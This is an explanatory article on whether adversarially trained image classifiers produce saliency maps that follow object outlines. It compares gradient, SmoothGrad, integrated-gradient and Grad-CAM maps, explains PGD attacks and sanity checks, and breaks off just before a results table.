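# Saliency maps of adversarially trained and standard image classifiers: do robust networks attend to object outlines?

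## What is a saliency map, and what makes a network robust?

A saliency map is a picture that assigns each pixel or region of an image a score for its importance to a neural network's output. People use these maps to investigate why an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into classes such as "gazelle" or "spoon", gave a particular answer. A standard network is a classifier trained only on unaltered images. A robust network is one trained so that it mostly keeps its answer when an adversary makes small, deliberately harmful changes to the image. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports recognisable edges in the maps of robust networks and apparent noise in those of standard ones. Whether this difference means that robust networks attend to object outlines depends a good deal on how one computes the map and what one means by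 "attend".

### From image to gradient

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. For each class $c$ it computes a score $S_c$, called the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log P_y$. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss.

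Training requires the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. The same procedure, backpropagation, also gives derivatives with respect to the pixels while the weights stay fixed. These derivatives form the input gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) turned into a saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a linear score, $S_c(I) = w_c^{T} I + b_c$, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is far from linear, but near a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of $S_c$ at $I_0$. The map shows their absolute values, taking the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. A bright pixel is therefore one where a tiny change would change the score a lot, which doesn't mean that the pixel contributed a lot to the score.

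Some papers plot the gradient of a logit and others the gradient of the loss. For cross-entropy the two stand in a simple relation,

$$\nabla L = -\nabla S_y + \sum_c P_c \nabla S_c,$$

so the loss gradient mixes in the gradients of competing classes, and it shrinks to nothing as $P_y$ approaches 1. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, plotted the logit of the predicted class. Comparisons between papers are a little loose for this reason alone.

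Displaying gradients as an image requires further choices, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that these can considerably change how the map looks. A few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest, and unless one caps these values (at the 99th percentile, say), the map may appear almost entirely black. Another choice is whether to keep the gradient's sign or show only its absolute value. The sign is informative for white digits on a black background, but absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs, perhaps because the same ball can be darker or lighter than its background.

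### What goes by the name of "attention map"

People use "attention map" for at least six different calculations. The simplest is the plain input gradient, which has a value for every pixel and usually looks noisy for standard networks.

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that much of the noise in plain gradient maps is meaningless. They changed an image gradually, by too little for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives at a single pixel varied widely. Their method, SmoothGrad, therefore adds random noise to around 50 copies of the image, computes the gradient for each and averages the results. The averaged map keeps its full resolution and looks cleaner. They leave open whether it is also more accurate, since the scattered pixels in the plain map might be central to the network's decision.

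Integrated gradients address another worry, that the gradient can be zero at a pixel that mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the rise of $x$ from 0 is the only reason why the output is 1. Their method averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$, for images usually a black one, to the actual input, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

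$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, this gives 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change. In general, the values for all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The map again has one value per pixel (or per colour channel).

Because of the multiplication, a black pixel on a black baseline gets the value zero however the network uses it. Smilkov and colleagues also warn that when a method multiplies by the image, a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. Any study of whether maps look like outlines should therefore first check whether the maps were multiplied by the image. The axioms behind the method don't settle the matter either. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, several sets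 of axioms single out the straight-line version, but each set fixes the path in advance.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) send a signal back through a ReLU only where both the unit's input and the incoming gradient are positive. The resulting maps are crisp and have pixel resolution, but they are not true gradients. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied the method to a photograph of a cat and a dog and got almost the same map for "cat" as for "dog". A map can therefore show clear contours even if it hardly depends on the class.

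Selvaraju and colleagues' method, Grad-CAM, uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids that record where in the image certain learnt patterns occur. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. For VGG and AlexNet, two older networks, the result has 14 by 14 cells and is then stretched to the size of the photograph. If the photograph is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Grad-CAM distinguishes the cat from the dog well, but it is far too coarse to trace an outline.

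Attention weights, finally, are found in transformers. A transformer for images cuts the picture into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and in each layer every patch takes in a mixture of information from all patches. The attention weights are the proportions of that mixture. The forward pass computes them without any gradient. Each layer has a separate set for every "head" within it, with one value per pair of patches. Selvaraju and colleagues also use "attention maps" for heatmaps of networks that have no such weights. Tsipras and colleagues saw edges in gradients, so saying that their networks "attend" to edges is a metaphor for saying that they are sensitive to them.

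### Small changes that flip the answer

An adversarial example is an image that is very close to an ordinary one but that the network misclassifies. The perturbation budget, epsilon ($\varepsilon$), defines how close it must be. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each pixel may change by at most $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may be at most $\varepsilon$, so an attacker may concentrate the change in one place. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 would allow a single pixel of a greyscale image to go from black to white.

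The budgets described as "small" vary widely. On the same scale, Tsipras and colleagues used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A change of that size is almost a third of the way from black to white and easy to see. They used 4/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.005 for a reduced version of the large photograph collection ImageNet. Their $\ell_2$ budgets for the three datasets were 1.5, 0.314 and 1, respectively.

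A classifier with four pixels is enough to show how the attack works. Let the score be a weighted sum with weights $w = (0.5, -0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$, and let a positive score mean "cat" and a negative one "dog". The image $x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4)$ gets

$$0.30 - 0.10 + 0.25 - 0.20 = 0.25,$$

a cat. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget does best to lower each pixel that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and to raise each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of these moves takes $0.5\varepsilon$ off the score. Together they take off $2\varepsilon$, where 2 is the sum of the absolute weights, and so any budget above 0.125 flips the sign. At $\varepsilon = 0.13$ the image becomes (0.47, 0.33, 0.37, 0.53) and its score −0.01, a dog.

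Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the score falls by $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of $w$, which is 1, so the attacker needs $\varepsilon$ greater than 0.25. In both cases the damage depends on the size of the gradient, but that size is measured in the dual of the norm that defines the budget. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of absolute values. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) build their theory of robust gradients on this fact in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*.

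With four pixels, the change has to be fairly large. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, and their small contributions add up. If a thousand pixels had weights of ±0.5, a change of 0.001 in each could move the score by 0.5.

For the same four pixels, two maps of one network can look very different. The plain gradient is $w$ itself, so its map of absolute values is the same even grey for every image. Integrated gradients from a black baseline give (0.30, −0.10, 0.25, −0.20), which adds up to the score and changes with the image. Both maps are correct, but the first shows how a small change to the pixels would affect the score, while the second divides the score among them.

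### Training against the attack

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, so one big step along it can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. In the $\ell_\infty$ version each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the image back inside the budget whenever it has strayed out. (The name speaks of descent, but the attacker is climbing the loss.)

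Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the aim as a min-max problem over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

The inner maximization finds the worst change $\delta$ that the budget $\mathcal{S}$ allows, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the changed images. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed batch. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

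All this assumes that PGD comes close to finding the worst-case perturbation. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around individual images and reached very similar losses nearly every time. This is good evidence but not proof, since a rare and much worse perturbation could still exist. Training also requires a strong attack, because networks trained against a single large gradient step learnt to resist that step but had no resistance to PGD.

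Robustness is also a matter of degree. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step attack. Bhusal and colleagues report 12.2% for their adversarially trained network on ImageNette, a ten-class extract of ImageNet, compared with 1.6% for the standard one. A network at 12.2% may not count as robust, and that doubt affects any conclusions drawn from its maps.

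Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate than standard ones on unaltered images. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the difference was slight on MNIST (98.8% against 99.2%) but larger on CIFAR-10 (87.3% against 95.2%). Bhusal and colleagues, using other networks and budgets, found that accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette.

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. They construct a dataset in which one feature agrees with the label, say, 95% of the time, and a great many others are each only weakly correlated with it. Combining the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy. But a small $\ell_\infty$ perturbation can reverse all of them at once, much as with the four pixels, and any classifier that reaches 99% accuracy on this dataset can have at most 19% under attack. A robust classifier has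 to rely on the strong feature, which gives 95%. This theorem is about an artificial dataset, and photographs may be different. On real images, they found that adversarial training could raise accuracy when training examples were scarce, most clearly for digits, but lowered it when the network had the full dataset. In either case, comparing the maps of a standard and a robust network usually means comparing two networks that differ in accuracy and may rely on different features.

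### Three things "attends to outlines" can mean

The weakest reading of the claim that robust networks attend to object outlines is that their saliency maps look like outlines. Researchers can check this by eye or by measuring how closely a map resembles the image or its edges. However, guided backpropagation shows that a map can look like an outline and still reveal little about how the network classifies the image.

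A second reading is that the map is faithful, in the sense that it marks the pixels the network's decision depends on. Testing this requires altering the image, for instance by removing the marked pixels and measuring how the score changes. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image with missing pixels looks unlike anything in the training set, so the score may drop for that reason alone. They could find no empirical test that separated errors in the map from errors in the network or from the effects of using unnatural images. A faithful map may also look noisy, if a standard network really does depend on scattered pixels.

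The strongest reading of the claim that robust networks attend to object outlines is that they recognise objects by their shape. The natural test of this doesn't need a saliency map. It involves changing an object's texture while keeping its shape, or the reverse, and checking whether the network's answer matches the shape or the texture. Even a perfectly faithful map full of crisp lines would not show whether the network uses shape, because textures have edges too. For instance, the "tiger cat" in Selvaraju and colleagues' example is a variety distinguished partly by its stripes. If a network recognised it by the stripes alone, a faithful map would contain many sharp contours but might not include the cat's outline.

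## What do the maps of the two networks look like on unaltered images?

The best-known pictures come from Tsipras and colleagues, who plotted loss gradients for MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and Restricted ImageNet, a dataset that merges related ImageNet classes into a few broad animal classes such as dog, bird, fish and insect. For each dataset they compared a standard network with two robust ones, one trained within an $\ell_\infty$ budget and the other within an $\ell_2$ budget. The budgets differed so much between datasets that "robust" means something different for each.

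In the digit maps, blue marks pixels with a positive gradient and red marks pixels with a negative one. For the photographs, the researchers clipped values to within three standard deviations of the mean and rescaled them to the range from 0 to 1. Pixels with almost no gradient therefore appear roughly mid-grey. Rescaling also hides the gradient's overall size, so a viewer can see where a network is most sensitive but not which of two networks is more sensitive. The researchers did nothing else to the maps, such as multiplying them by the image, so the contours must come from the gradient itself.

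The robust networks' maps show the strokes of the digits, rough but recognisable objects in the small photographs, and the contours of the animals. The standard networks' maps look like noise. An appendix repeats the comparison for ten randomly chosen images, so the result is unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of examples. However, the comparison is made by eye, and Tsipras and colleagues call these experiments "only exploratory".

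They also trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens. As with the four-pixel classifier, the gradient map is the same for every image, so it can't follow the outline of any particular digit. The maps still differed between the two kinds of training, because the standard classifier put weight on pixels that barely correlate with the label, while the robust one used only a few strongly correlated pixels. Some of the apparent noise in a standard network's map may therefore be real sensitivity to weakly informative pixels.

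Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, plotted loss gradients for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with the same clipping. They also found the maps easy to read, with even the edges of animals' faces visible. But in a picture of a car, the gradients were large on some lettering in the background. These gradients were much weaker in a variant with an attention module, which weights each position in a late layer by how well its features fit a summary of the whole image. The module's weights, which are attention weights in the literal sense, were largest on parts such as an animal's head and legs or an aeroplane's wings. Liu and JaJa show these weights only for their own robust model, so it is unclear whether a standard network with the same module would attend to anything else.

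They also used a measure that doesn't depend on a human viewer. They had a standard network, trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, classify the gradient maps as if they were photographs. It classified 26.8% of the plain robust network's maps correctly and 30.3% of their variant's, where guessing would give 10%. They give no figure for a standard network's maps, so this test can't be used to compare robust and standard networks.

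### Larger structures and less fine texture

*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2019) used the full ImageNet dataset and two convolutional networks, AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-50. The networks were adversarially trained using an attack with a single gradient step and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.005. The robust ResNet-50 also withstood 81% of PGD attacks of the same size, while the standard one withstood less than 1%. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images from 75.8% to 71.5%.

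For ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-101, the researchers compared five kinds of map: the gradient of the logit, the gradient of the loss, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients (without the usual multiplication by the image). The maps from both plain gradients were easier to read for the robust network. Guided backpropagation gave clear maps with a recognisable main object for both networks, but the texture of an insect's wing or a dog's hair appeared only in the standard network's map. The researchers conclude that robust networks respond to larger structures and are less sensitive to fine texture.

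To see what individual filters respond to, they also searched for the inputs that activate them most strongly. For filters in the deeper layers, the robust network's inputs had larger patterns and less small coloured clutter than the standard network's. The two networks' first-layer filters had similar patterns, but the robust network's had smaller values, which would make it less sensitive to faint edges.

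Itazuri and colleagues then altered the test photographs and measured accuracy without retraining the networks. One alteration was a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood (here 5 by 5 pixels). This removes specks and weak edges but leaves strong edges sharp. After repeated filtering, the robust AlexNet and ResNet-50 became more accurate than the standard versions. Under Gaussian blur, which softens all edges alike, the standard networks remained more accurate. Reversing the colours reduced accuracy to 32.4% for the standard ResNet-50 and 23.3% for the robust one. They also used Stylized ImageNet, in which style transfer replaces the textures of each photograph but mostly keeps its shapes. On these images, the standard ResNet-50 was 6.9% accurate and the robust one 11.1%; for AlexNet the figures were 4.2% and 5.1%.

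They take the median-filter result to suggest that robust networks use strong edges such as an object's silhouette. The result supports the use of strong edges reasonably well, but not of silhouettes in particular, because the filter also preserves strong edges inside the object and in the background. The stylised photographs are only weak evidence that robust networks use shape. The robust ResNet-50 did better on them than the standard one, but it still lost about 60 percentage points, far more than one would expect of a network that recognised objects mainly by their shape.

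### Skin lesions and "visual coherence"

Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, tested whether adversarial training makes saliency maps more coherent and shape-based on medical images, as Zhang and Zhu had reported for natural photographs. They expected small changes in texture to matter more in medical images. They used 2,400 training images and 897 test images from HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 dermatological images, and chose equal numbers of melanomas, moles and benign keratoses. Starting from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, they trained one version on the lesions in the standard way and others adversarially, against seven-step PGD attacks with $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.5 to 9.

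They judged the maps by eye for "visual coherence", meaning that a map mainly highlights the object of interest and not the background. They did this only for images that the network had classified correctly. They argue that existing numerical measures rely on altering the input, which makes less sense for networks trained to withstand alterations.

The robust networks did better by this criterion. The standard network's gradient map was noisy and bore little relation to the lesion, while the robust networks' gradients lay mostly inside it. A robust network's integrated-gradients map of one melanoma followed the colour changes within the lesion, which are a common sign of melanoma. Margeloiu and colleagues used random noise as the baseline for integrated gradients because the usual black baseline would give a dark lesion almost no importance.

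However, some robust maps picked out hairs or dark regions, and others stayed noisy. In one image, the hairs dominated at a budget of 1 and the lesion only at larger budgets, and the maps became very noisy again from about 8 upwards. Networks that differed only in their random seed gave visibly different maps. Grad-CAM maps stayed on the lesion at a budget of 1.5 but spread over the surrounding skin at others. Occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the predicted probability falls, gave well-placed maps at a budget of 4.5 but not at 3.5.

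Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that each image may have its own best training budget, the one that gives the clearest map. That would be a poor way to choose, because each budget produces a different network. The maps would be bound to look good, but they would explain different networks for different images. Judging maps by visual coherence is also biased, because if a standard network really did use the skin around the lesion, a faithful map of it would count as incoherent.

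In a further experiment, the researchers froze the early layers of a robust network and gave the later layers some more standard training. This raised accuracy by about 3% and made the maps less noisy. They conjecture that the maps' coherence comes from the robust early layers, which detect simple features such as edges.

### Edges, silhouettes and distinguishing parts

A viewer who sees an "outline" in a map may mean any strong edge in the image, the silhouette (the boundary between the object and its background), or the parts that distinguish the object's class from others. For a handwritten digit, these are almost the same, because the stroke has the only edges in the image, is the whole object, and has the shape that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. We therefore can't tell from the MNIST maps which of the three a robust network responds to.

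In photographs, strong edges and object outlines don't always coincide, and the published pictures mainly support the claim that the maps follow strong edges. The maps highlight the lettering behind the car and the hairs across the lesion, which have strong edges but are not part of the object. Silhouettes often appear too, because an object's boundary tends to be among the strongest edges in a picture. There is much less evidence that the maps highlight the features that distinguish a class. The best example is the melanoma's changes of colour, which are not an outline. Liu and JaJa's pictures, which highlight heads, legs and wings, are weaker evidence because they show attention weights and because legs don't distinguish a cat from a dog.

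### Would an untrained network draw the same edges?

An edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training, also turns a photograph into contours. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, and devised two tests to tell such maps from edge detection. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared each new map with the original. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map that depends on what the network has learnt should differ in both comparisons.

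Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's, failed because their maps barely changed when the weights were randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several more blocks of layers had been randomised. SmoothGrad's map changed a lot, although the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes what is left after randomisation as a noisy edge detector.

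Adebayo and colleagues explain the edges with a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it isn't. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is then

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m} \, w_{km}.$$

In a uniform region all the ReLUs are in the same state and the gradient is constant. At an edge some of them switch, and the gradient changes.

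A filter can produce a map that marks edges without any training. Suppose the filter takes twice a pixel's brightness minus 1.5 times that of its right-hand neighbour, and a row of pixels reads 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, continuing in the same way on both sides. The ReLU is active everywhere except at the last dark pixel, where the filter gives 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8. The gradient is therefore 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 at every pixel except the two on either side of the edge, where it is −1.5 and 2. Adebayo and colleagues only conjecture that the same holds for many stacked layers, but Itazuri and colleagues found that nearly all their kinds of map were readable even for ResNets with random weights. A contour in a map therefore doesn't prove that the network has learnt anything about the object.

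The pictures by Tsipras and colleagues use plain gradients, which passed. That is weaker support than it seems. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that noise passes the test easily. A common measure of the similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$, called SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

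where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of about zero, so they count as very different, and the method passes. Adebayo and colleagues tested standard networks, whose gradients do look like noise. Researchers still use the test, but with more caution: *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges its shortcomings.

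The failure of guided backpropagation matters more for Itazuri and colleagues, because their clearest evidence about texture comes from that method. They ran their own check and got visibly different maps from random, standard and robust ResNets, so they dispute that the method ignores the weights. Comparing two networks also reduces the problem somewhat. The standard and robust networks have the same architecture and receive the same photograph, so any difference between their maps must come from the weights.

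The difference between the two networks' maps need not come from the weights that determine the classification, though. Binder and colleagues randomised all the layers of a VGG-16 network above the twelfth, and maps made by another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, still showed the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers. The lack of wing and hair textures in the robust networks' maps could likewise come from their early filters, which would fit both the smaller first-layer values and Margeloiu and colleagues' conjecture.

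Saliency maps are harder to interpret when the photograph shows a single centred object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a random and a trained network may highlight the same object because there is nothing else to highlight. They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. With both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both objects. A similar test on a standard and a robust network would show whether the robust network's contours follow the object it names or every strong edge in the picture.

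## What happens to the maps when the image is perturbed?

A small perturbation can change the network's prediction, or it can change the map while the prediction stays the same. A large perturbation can turn the image into a picture of something else. Most illustrations of maps changing under a successful attack come from standard networks, and the best-known attacks on maps also targeted these networks.

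### When the attack changes the answer

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, used class activation maps (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, to study attacked ImageNet photographs. CAM combines the same grids as Grad-CAM but takes their weights directly from the network's linear output layer instead of a gradient. For each photograph, the researchers mapped both the true class and the attacker's target class on the clean and attacked images, giving four maps. In one example, the attack makes the network classify a badger as a "computer". The brightest region of the badger map fades, while the region that already gave some support to "computer" in the clean image grows stronger.

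To test how the perturbation relates to the maps, the researchers divided each image into cells of 13 by 13 pixels and removed the perturbation from one cell at a time. They recorded how far the true class's logit recovered and how far the wrong class's logit fell. When an attack turned a Japanese spaniel into a "bullfrog", the cells that mainly suppressed the true class lay on the dog's face, where the spaniel map was brightest, and those that mainly promoted "bullfrog" lay where the bullfrog map was brightest. But how well the whole perturbation matches the map depends on the attack. In 5,000 examples, the match was worst for a gradient-sign attack, which changes every pixel, and best for an attack designed to concentrate its changes in a few regions.

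Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, used Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 to compare PGD with an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. Under PGD, the map for the predicted class stayed in much the same region of the image. The map for the true class was badly distorted, and the map for the wrong class moved towards where the true class's map had been. The few-pixel attack barely changed the true class's map, but shifted the wrong class's map either towards the altered pixels or away from them. These observations come from a handful of images, without aggregate statistics.

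They also plotted pixel-level maps with guided backpropagation, in which PGD spread the sensitivity out around the object. These maps are weaker evidence because guided backpropagation did so badly in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. They may still be of some use, since Gu and Tresp (2019) found in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* that such maps mostly reconstruct the image but contain some information about the class.

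### Whose map is it?

Kotyan and Vargas's PGD result supports opposite conclusions depending on which class's maps are compared. The network's "attention" stays in place if the maps before and after the attack are plotted for the predicted class, but it is lost if both are plotted for the true class. The first comparison is confounded because the attack changes the predicted class, so the two maps are for different classes.

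In a linear classifier, the gradient map of each class's logit is that logit's weights, whatever the image. An attack that changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog" changes neither class's map. But a program that plots the map for the predicted class will switch from the cat weights to the dog weights, and the viewer will see a large change in "attention" even though the network's sensitivity hasn't changed. A fair comparison therefore plots the same class before and after the attack, and preferably shows maps for both the true and the wrong class.

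Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, prove that looking at one class can mislead. Let $I(x,c)$ be the map of image $x$ for class $c$, and suppose that its values add up to the logit $f_c(x)$. This is the completeness property, which CAM has (up to a scaling factor) and which integrated gradients have if the baseline's logit is about zero. If an attack changes the answer from $y$ to $y'$, then

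$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1+\|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\Big)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big).$$

Because each saliency map adds up to its class's logit, a perturbation that changes the predicted class must also change the maps. Suppose the clean image has a cat logit of 5 and a dog logit of 1. For "dog" to win, the fall in the cat logit and the rise in the dog logit must total at least 4. The values in the two maps must therefore also change by at least 4 in total, or 2 per map on average, however small the perturbation is.

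Earlier work had suggested that an attacker could easily fool the classifier while leaving the map intact. Boopathy and colleagues reproduced this with an attack designed to preserve only the true class's map, but the wrong class's map changed even more than under an ordinary PGD attack. When they designed the attack to preserve both maps, as measured by the formula above, the difference remained large even with bigger budgets.

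The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, whose values don't add up to the logit. It also concerns how much a map changes, not where it changes. If every value in the cat map shrank by half, the change would be large by this measure, but the two maps would look identical in most software, which rescales a map before displaying it. This may explain cases like the one in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (2019), where the maps of a red-winged blackbird and its misclassified adversarial copy look quite similar.

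### Attacks on the map

An attacker may also target the saliency map instead of the prediction. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) look for the perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ budget that changes the map most while keeping the predicted label the same. Their attack resembles PGD but maximises a measure of the change in the map instead of the loss. One version lowers the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third shifts importance to a region the attacker chooses.

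The attack needs the gradient of a gradient, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network because the network is piecewise linear. The researchers therefore replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth function of nearly the same shape, to compute the perturbation, and then applied it to the original network.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tests attacks on the saliency maps of SqueezeNet, a small standard network, using 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. One attack changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. It moved the bright region of a lorry's map from the lorry to a cloud above it, while the network still classified the image as "trailer truck". This worked for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image. Integrated gradients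 were the hardest of the three to attack.

More surprisingly, the maps changed a lot without any attack. When the researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel's value by 8, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The change may look smaller than this figure suggests, because the top 1,000 are only 2% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph, and in a speckled map a pixel can drop out when its neighbour takes its place. The lorry and the cloud are more worrying, because the importance moved from one object to another.

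Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this fragility to the network rather than the saliency method. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity, which differs between the original and perturbed images. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, so the map is fragile where the score surface is strongly curved.

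It isn't obvious that adversarial training should make the maps more stable. Training against attacks on the prediction keeps the loss low throughout the perturbation budget, but a function whose value barely changes can still have a slope that varies widely. For example, $0.01\sin(100x)$ never strays more than 0.01 from zero, yet its slope swings between 1 and −1. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured, for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the angle between the direction that most changes the score and the direction that most changes the map. They conclude that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal, so protecting against one doesn't necessarily protect against the other.

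A more direct defence is to train the network against attacks on its saliency map. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that this training made gradient maps of MNIST digits much more stable with little effect on accuracy. The maps of unperturbed digits also looked better, much as they do after ordinary adversarial training.

### Curvature and the stability of maps

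The most detailed comparison of standard and robust networks on perturbed images is by Bhusal and colleagues. They begin with a network of a single layer, $f(x)=H(\langle w,x\rangle)$, where $H$ is now a smooth activation function. Its gradient is $H'(\langle w,x\rangle)\,w$. When the image changes from $x$ to $x'$, the weights stay the same and only the factor $H'$ changes, by at most the largest value of $|H''|$ times the change in $\langle w,x\rangle$. That change is in turn at most $\|w\|\,\|x'-x\|$. Putting these together gives

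$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\;\le\;\sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\|.$$

The map is thus stable if the activation has little curvature and the weights are small. The bound for integrated gradients has a similar term and a second that depends on the slope of $H$. The second term arises because integrated gradients multiply by the image, so the map changes whenever the pixels do.

In the four-pixel cat example from earlier, the weights have length 1 and the score is 0.25. Let $H$ be softplus, whose second derivative is never more than 0.25. A perturbation of 0.1 per pixel, which has Euclidean length 0.2, lowers the score inside $H$ to 0.05, so the image is still classified as a cat. The bound limits the change in the gradient to 0.05. The gradient changes by almost that much, because the factor $H'$ falls from 0.562 to 0.512.

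But the map is still an even grey across all four pixels, only slightly dimmer. In a one-layer network every image's map is a multiple of $w$, so no perturbation can move a bright spot from a lorry to a cloud. The bound therefore describes changes in a map's overall strength, whereas the interesting changes in real networks are in its pattern. It also assumes a smooth activation, and ReLUs aren't smooth. The bound gives a reason to suspect that curvature matters in deep networks, but it doesn't prove that adversarial training reduces curvature enough to steady their maps.

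### Three ways of training, compared

Bhusal and colleagues trained three networks on each of three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (FMNIST), which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, and ImageNette. One network was standard, one was adversarially trained, and one was adversarially trained with an extra smoothing block. They averaged their measures of the maps over 1,000 test images that all three networks had classified correctly, which also rules out a changed class as a confound. The table gives the results for plain gradients.

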